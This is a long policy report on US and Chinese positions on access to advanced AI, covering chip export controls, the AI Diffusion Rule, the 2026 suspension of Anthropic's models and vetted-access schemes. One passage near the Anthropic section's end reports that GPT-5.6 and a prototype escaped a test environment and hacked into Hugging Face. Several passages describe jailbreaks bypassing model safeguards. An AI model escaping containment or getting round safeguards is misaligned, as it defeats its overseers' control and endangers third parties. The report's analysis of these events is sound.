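# American and Chinese Visions of Who Should Have Access to Advanced AI

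## What access to advanced AI means and how states came to control it

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments publicly take different positions on who should be able to use it. American officials speak mainly of security. They want other countries to adopt American technology, but they want to keep its most powerful parts away from rivals, above all China. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, committed to "the global adoption of American technology" and pledged to stop uses that threaten national security. Chinese officials speak of development and openness. In June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned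 by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, Mbachu (2026) presented the two positions as rival offers to the rest of the world, one market-driven and the other open-source.

For a country, access to advanced AI can mean buying the chips it runs on, using a finished model over the internet, holding a copy of the model, or learning how to build one. Different people control each kind of access, and some kinds are much harder to take back than others.

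### Four kinds of access

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. One American company, Nvidia, had 92 per cent of the GPU market in 2025, according to Emmie Hine's essay *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. A foreign buyer therefore needs a willing seller and, for the best chips, often the US government's consent. Washington exercises this power through export controls, which by law require a licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign persons or places. For example, the Commerce Department first required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, then approved the sales in August 2025 on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls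 and China* (2025).

The same law covers goods that never enter the United States. Since 2020 the department has applied its rules to any firm in the world that uses American technology or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The buyer's government can also restrict sales. After the H20 approval, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. The US government can refuse the next licence, but it has no practical way to recall a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre. By contrast, when a customer rents processors over the internet, the data centre's owner can cut off access the same day.

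Most people use advanced AI through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. With API access, they use the model over the internet while it stays on the provider's computers. A bank in Nairobi, for example, might send its customers' questions to a model in an American data centre and get answers within seconds. The provider grants access by opening an account and ends it by closing one. A government can force a provider to restrict access. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* interprets this as a sign that export controls are spreading from hardware to AI systems.

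Only a few companies provide access to the leading American models, so API access is easy to interrupt on a large scale. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of American and Chinese policies by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, argues that pressure on one or two providers can spread through the whole American AI industry and to everyone who depends on it.

A customer whose account is closed keeps what it has already learned from the model. The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company could send a leading model a million mathematics problems, save the worked solutions, and train its own cheaper model to produce similar ones. If the provider notices and bars the company, the cheaper model still works. American officials accuse China of copying American AI this way, and China denies it, as The Straits Times'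 *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported before the two presidents met in September. Jernite and colleagues doubt that distillation explains much of the quality of Chinese models, because the American companies' own figures show very little use of their models by developers such as DeepSeek. Those figures are probably a minimum, though, since a developer intent on copying would have good reason not to register under its own name.

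Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it on their own computers without an account. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and modify, subject to its licence. A hospital in São Paulo could download such a model, disconnect the machine from the internet, and train the model further on its own records, and the developer could neither see this nor stop it. This further training is called fine-tuning. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2024 request for public comment from NTIA, another agency of the US Commerce Department, uses fine-tuning to distinguish "fully closed" models from open ones, which outsiders can adapt using widely available computing.

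The developer decides whether to release a model's weights, and a state can forbid the release beforehand. Once the weights are released, nobody can withdraw them, because copies sit on thousands of machines in many countries. The developer can still keep its next model closed, so users of open weights have a fixed version and no guarantee of a newer one. They also need chips to run it. A model with 250 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of six Nvidia H100 chips.

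No single body controls know-how, the ability to build a strong model. It spreads through universities, published papers, shared code and engineers who change jobs. Governments can share it deliberately through capacity building, meaning training, equipment and technical help that let a country develop or use AI itself. They can also restrict it, since export law covers technology as well as goods, but they cannot take back what people have already learned, and many routes stay open. Congressional Research Service analysts list research and development, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the channels that American chip controls had left open to China.

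Producing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes training compute as well as skill. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about two months on 50,000 such chips, or more than four and a half years on 1,700. Regulators find the measure convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, it is a rough guide to a model's ability, since better methods can achieve the same performance with fewer operations.

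### From the 2022 chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

American policy began with chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on advanced processors and the equipment for making them, which cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for frontier models, whether for military or civilian use.

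Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the new limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. That slows a training run spread over many chips but leaves each chip's calculating power largely intact. In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by basing its limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20 in response. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative the same month as the tighter rules.

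In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing from China and a limited set of other countries to the whole world. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the purpose was to have the world's AI run "on American rails".

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. China, Russia, North Korea and other states that Washington regarded as adversaries faced a presumption that the Bureau would deny their applications. Nearly everyone else fell in the middle, where the terms depended on the size of the order and the standing of the buyer:

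- An order of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence and did not count against any national limit.
- Buyers without special status could together import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country.
- A government that aligned its own export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's could double that limit to 100,000.
- A single company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 over two years.

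Under the assumptions in the training example above, a university with 1,700 chips would need years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A country that pooled its whole allowance of 50,000 chips could do so in about two months, so the chip limits alone would not have prevented frontier training in middle-tier countries.

The rule's control on weights was aimed at that gap. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government could adjust. Companies needed a licence to send such weights abroad unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries. Those recipients could hold the weights in a secure facility anywhere outside China and the other countries under an American arms embargo. According to the rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control also applied to models trained on American chips in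 foreign data centres, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions of controlled models. The government also used the rule to warn cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the allied group train such a model carried a substantial risk of an illegal export.

The rule exempted open weights, and the White House stressed that it did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. This was consistent with American export law, which has long excluded published information. A developer would therefore need a licence to send closed weights to a Brazilian company for storage on a guarded server, but not to post equally powerful weights for anyone to download, even though only the closed weights could later be deleted.

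Hardly any of this took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that companies had 120 days to comply, which put the main deadline at 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the new administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified this on the grounds that the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration rejected a worldwide system of ranks and quotas but kept the older controls on China. The same day, it also warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models.

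Since then Washington has decided much of its chip export policy case by case. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The following month the Bureau began reviewing license applications for some advanced chips individually instead of presuming denial. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes this change as a relaxation for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria.

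The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including the entry for model weights on the list of controlled items, as Morrison Foerster reported. The same rule tightened control over rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 advanced GPUs by the Diffusion Rule's figures. Data centres that already served such customers above that level got 90 days to obtain a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that week that no further chip restrictions were necessary because "the remote access has been curtailed", as reported in PBS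 News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### DeepSeek R1, two action plans and the present line-up

Five days after the Diffusion Rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much the rule's exemption for open weights could matter. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to o1, then the leading reasoning model that the American company OpenAI offered to the public. OpenAI kept o1's weights private, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1 under a licence that allowed commercial use and expressly permitted distillation.

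The American control on model weights would not have covered R1, for two reasons. Its weights were open, and its base model, DeepSeek's V3, had taken only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip that Nvidia built to fit the 2022 limits, so the release did not show that Chinese developers could do without American hardware.

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments each set out their position in a national plan. China's came three days after the American one, as Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* noted. President Trump introduced the American plan with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the plan proposed to sell American chips, models and applications to countries that joined an American-led alliance. The Chinese plan proposed governance through the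 United Nations, open-source communities and help for developing countries. The plans also overlap. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* points out that both endorse open-source development and that the American one treats open-weight models as strategically important. Hine's comparison for the Australian Institute of International Affairs found the Chinese plan less specific.

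As of December 2026, the strongest models are American and closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to them but keep the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. China also has more organisations releasing large open models. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original open model with at least 250 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. This count doesn't measure the quality of the models. A buyer in a third country usually gets the stronger model as a service, which the provider or the US government can cut off. The Chinese alternative is somewhat weaker, but the buyer can keep using it once it is downloaded.

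## The American case for limiting the strongest models to trusted users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and by the end of the day nobody could use them. The order lasted 18 days. The US government had never before used export law to decide who may use a model that stays on its developer's computers. Officials had argued since April that a few models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to matter to national security. They said access should therefore begin with "trusted partners", their term for users whom the government or the developer has vetted.

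### A head start for defenders

The argument began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April but did not release widely because of its hacking ability. Without safeguards, such a model can reportedly find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and write working code to exploit them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

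A bank can use an advanced model to find weaknesses in its own systems, and a foreign intelligence service can use the same model to break into the bank. The attacker's job is quicker because, once somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a repair and thousands of customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can strike before the repairs are in place. Giving hospitals, banks and power companies access some weeks earlier lets them fix many of the flaws before attackers can use the model to find them.

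Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", grew worried about advanced AI partly because of warnings from financial institutions. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that they had told him advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of them. In April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. In an interview after the meeting, covered in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large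 language model" and predicted the same from other companies.

Bessent also treats Mythos as an asset in the competition with China. In April he praised it as a step that would keep America ahead, but put the American lead at only three to six months (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). In May he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and said the government did not want to "stifle innovation" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that he was looking for "the proper equilibrium to make sure that we can maintain our lead".

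Bessent estimates that Chinese developers are three to six months behind. If he is right, American banks have about that long to repair their systems before a comparable model exists outside American control. Restricting the American model for longer than that would stop few serious rivals from getting the same abilities.

In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that Anthropic's models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Instead of stealing the weights, an intelligence service could open an account under a false name and get around the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests (jailbreaking).

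Anthropic largely accepts that safeguards can fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company suspected that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaking, and expected that someone would eventually find methods that unlock a wide range of abilities. Even if filters are unreliable, a provider can still control who holds an account. This is the strongest part of the case for vetted access, because it holds even when the developer has built its safeguards well.

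### The executive order of 2 June

The administration first tried a voluntary scheme. President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The final order allowed up to 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman reads as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

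Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework that would let a developer:

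- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose with the government which trusted partners get the model early.

The order also put the head-start argument into practice through two measures. It directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

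Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's compute threshold, a classified test measures the ability that worries officials, but a developer cannot tell how its model would score without asking them.

Trump's order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed one through the order, because it cited no existing statute that would authorize one and Congress had passed no new one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export law for that authority.

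### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. The company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

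Three days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). The administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 that afternoon.

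Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. He wrote that "until further notice" the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) includes these passages and the letter's threat of criminal and civil penalties.

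Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because the requirement covered foreign persons, including those inside the United States. The company could have blocked connections from abroad, but a Canadian engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa is also a foreign person under export law, as were some of Anthropic's own staff. It had no reliable way to sort customers by nationality, and the requirement took effect at once, so any account it left open might have broken the law.

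Officials may have wanted that result. In a social media post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a reporter wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the ban meant the company could not offer the model, and that Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The post alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the demand officials had made earlier the same day.

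Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

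Sacks instead said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

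The government published neither the demonstration nor its assessment. The most detailed public account came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product. The value of withdrawing Fable depended on how much more an attacker could do with the bypassed model than with models already on sale. If the difference was very small, withdrawing Fable alone protected almost nobody, however imperfect its safeguards were.

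### Suspicions about the motive

Many observers doubted that the government's concern was only technical. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were "not that seriously spooked by the model" and were using the law against a company they disliked.

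Within a week of the order, Trump told Axios that he didn't see Anthropic as a security threat and that the company had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026). By September, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked" in an interview with Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026).

The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks after the order is better evidence of its motives than either remark. It asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which suggests that hostility toward Anthropic was not the only motive. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, with penalties attached, three days after launching its model. The technical worry may well have been real, and hostility may still have shaped how officials acted on it, but the public record is not enough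 to separate the two.

### The return of Mythos and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. The company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

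Fable 5 stayed under control even though it had extra safeguards and Mythos was the model Anthropic had kept from the public. This follows from the argument for trusted users. A hospital network or power company on an approved list has little reason to attack anyone, so it matters less what the model would agree to do for it. Fable was open to hundreds of millions of people, so its safety depended on its filters.

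This first step did not include allies. The June order had made no exception for them, so Britain's researchers lost a model that their own government's institute had helped to test. Gizmodo wrote that even America's closest partners could no longer use two of the most advanced models ever built, and suggested that Washington might use the ban as leverage at that week's G7 summit, where leaders went on to discuss trusted partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, described a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics. The administration argued that the risk of diversion extended to friendly countries. Lutnick's letter concerned Chinese and Russian intelligence, but it required a licence for every destination. That risk may explain why an allied country needed checks, but not why approved American firms could bring back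 their foreign employees while an allied bank with the same defensive purpose had to wait.

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had planned a broad launch, but it announced the limited preview as part of its continuing work with the government.

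OpenAI complied, but it did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports the company's fuller objection, which was that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Restricting a model to 20 companies gives those companies a head start but leaves every other defender with an older model.

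RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, also raised a commercial objection, warning that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A 30-day review is a sixth to a third of the lead that Bessent claimed, so it could set American companies back considerably if every model had to wait that long. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. Bessent answered such complaints by saying that the government was weighing innovation against safety, though no official has published how it does this.

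Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them before others pointed them out;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
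- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that he had set no criteria for doing so and no standard for the rest of the industry. Customers, who had lost the models without notice, got no assurance that it would not happen again.

These terms address misuse by outsiders but offer less protection against what a model does during its developer's own tests. Vetting customers would not have prevented the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, less than two weeks after the government had cleared GPT-5.6. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 and an unreleased prototype had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

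### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department regularly sends is-informed letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before announcing a wider public rule. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review. The letters are therefore quick to issue, but few people check the legal reasoning before a company has to obey.

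Lutnick relied on two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might be diverted to military-intelligence users in listed countries.

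Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for the fear of diversion. But they call it unprecedented to use a provision about listed countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Another problem is determining what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

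Export law applies most naturally to model weights, because they are the technology itself, and the AI Diffusion Rule had treated them that way. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic employees who were neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

The regulations apply less obviously to the models' answers. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, so a reply containing attack code might qualify. But Lutnick had named the models and no particular kind of answer, and he had not identified the controlled items that those answers would help anyone build.

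The government's case is weakest on access, which is what the letter restricted. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user types a request and gets a reply, without ever seeing the weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the bureau distinguished releasing a technology from giving someone potential access to it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, the bureau had also held that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions for years.

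The government's best reply would be that distillation lets a rival copy part of the technology just by questioning the model. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code that people write, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The analogy is good as long as both kinds of copying are slow and incomplete. If distillation turned out to be much cheaper, or to reproduce much more of the original's ability, a court would have reason to treat it differently.

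In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending in June, and both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown took it as a sign that the bureau did not yet have that power. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already holds, so the bill is evidence for their reading but not proof. The bureau's November 2026 rule on rented chips mainly licenses the supply of the hardware, so the bureau does not have to argue that someone who uses a computer over the internet has received an export.

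On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. It argued that the directive exceeded the department's authority and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from control. Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week later, so the courts may never rule on the directive's legality in this case. Until a court rules or Congress acts, the department can send another such letter, and the company that receives it will have to choose between obeying and risking prosecution.

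### How the government decides access now

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that Trump's order had called for, but declined to publish it. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it amounts to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government promised a voluntary scheme, forced one company's models off the market, asked another company to limit its release, and then gave that company permission to go ahead. No single step was a licence, but any developer could see what might follow if it refused to cooperate.

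Kessler gave this reading some support when he was asked what would make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The administration still describes the framework as voluntary, and OpenAI also called its own participation voluntary. That is formally correct, because no published rule obliges a developer to take part, but Kessler's warning probably matters more to a company deciding whether to submit its next model.

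Trump's opponents are not the only critics. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, referred to "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" after the White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos without specific legal authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary order had in practice created compulsory preapproval.

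Most of these critics agree with officials that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Amodei had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Without such limits, he warns, a president could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Kessler responded to calls for more rules by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

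In October the legal publication Lawfare published Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, which listed what outsiders still could not find out: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, had sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

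Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The June export controls do not apply to it, because Lutnick had withdrawn them. Anthropic chooses its own customers. But it has promised to work with the government on protocols for future models, and the framework provides for officials to help choose the earliest users. The public cannot see how much say officials had over Mythos 5.2, and a foreign bank or ministry that wants the model cannot look up how to qualify.

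## The American case for supplying allies with US technology

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI around the world less than a year before the department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. A health ministry that builds its records system on American chips, an American cloud and an American model would find it expensive to switch later, because its staff, data and software fit that system. The first company to sell therefore tends to keep the customer, and officials want that company to be American. In March 2026 William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said the United States could stay ahead in AI only if it was able to "export our AI to allies around the world" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)).

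Advocates of supplying allies fear a repeat of what happened with 5G mobile networks. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) describes how Chinese equipment could again end up in critical systems across the developing world, in contested markets such as Southeast Asia and Latin America. China cannot yet offer chips as good as America's, but it can combine the chips it does export with other infrastructure and state backing that American companies struggle to match.

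### Exports and open models in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed an executive order on AI exports. The plan proposed exporting the whole American AI stack, or all the layers needed to run AI, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It described failing to meet foreign demand as "an unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, saw this as a clear change from the Biden administration, whose AI Diffusion Rule had angered allies and partners.

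Under the plan, allies that join the alliance should adopt American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not. If Washington stopped an American firm from selling China a part for chip-making machines, a Japanese competitor would be expected to refuse the order too. For allies that did not comply, the plan recommended using secondary tariffs and the rule that extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It also proposed exploring chip features that verify location, to detect chips that end up in countries not allowed to have them.

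Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply with every layer of AI technology. An ally with its own chip designers or AI developers would want to sell as well as buy, but the plan offers it little. The administration later gave such companies a limited role.

The plan also favours open-weight models because startups can build on them without depending on one provider, and businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Researchers also need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". It therefore calls for "leading open models founded on American values".

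The government promised fairly modest help. It would try to make it easier for startups and academics to rent large-scale computing, which often requires long contracts they cannot afford, and it would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. Developers would still decide whether to release their models' weights, and none of the recommended measures would pay a company to release a frontier model. Nearly a year and a half later, the best open-weight models are still Chinese.

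Open weights also fit poorly with the rest of the export policy. A foreign ministry that has downloaded an American model has less reason to fear dependence than one that rents a closed model, but the US government also has less influence over the ministry.

### What goes into an export package

Trump's order, Executive Order 14320, told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that bid together. Its stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. According to Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), each proposal had to cover five layers:

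- computer hardware, including chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for those models;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or education.

The department published the detailed rules in April 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). They concern "pre-set" consortia, which offer a complete package to foreign buyers in general and do not need a customer in advance. A buyer can take only some of the layers.

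The company leading a consortium must be American, and a US subsidiary of a foreign parent does not qualify. Foreign companies can be members unless they or their majority owners come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The department presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States, but a package below that level is not automatically excluded.

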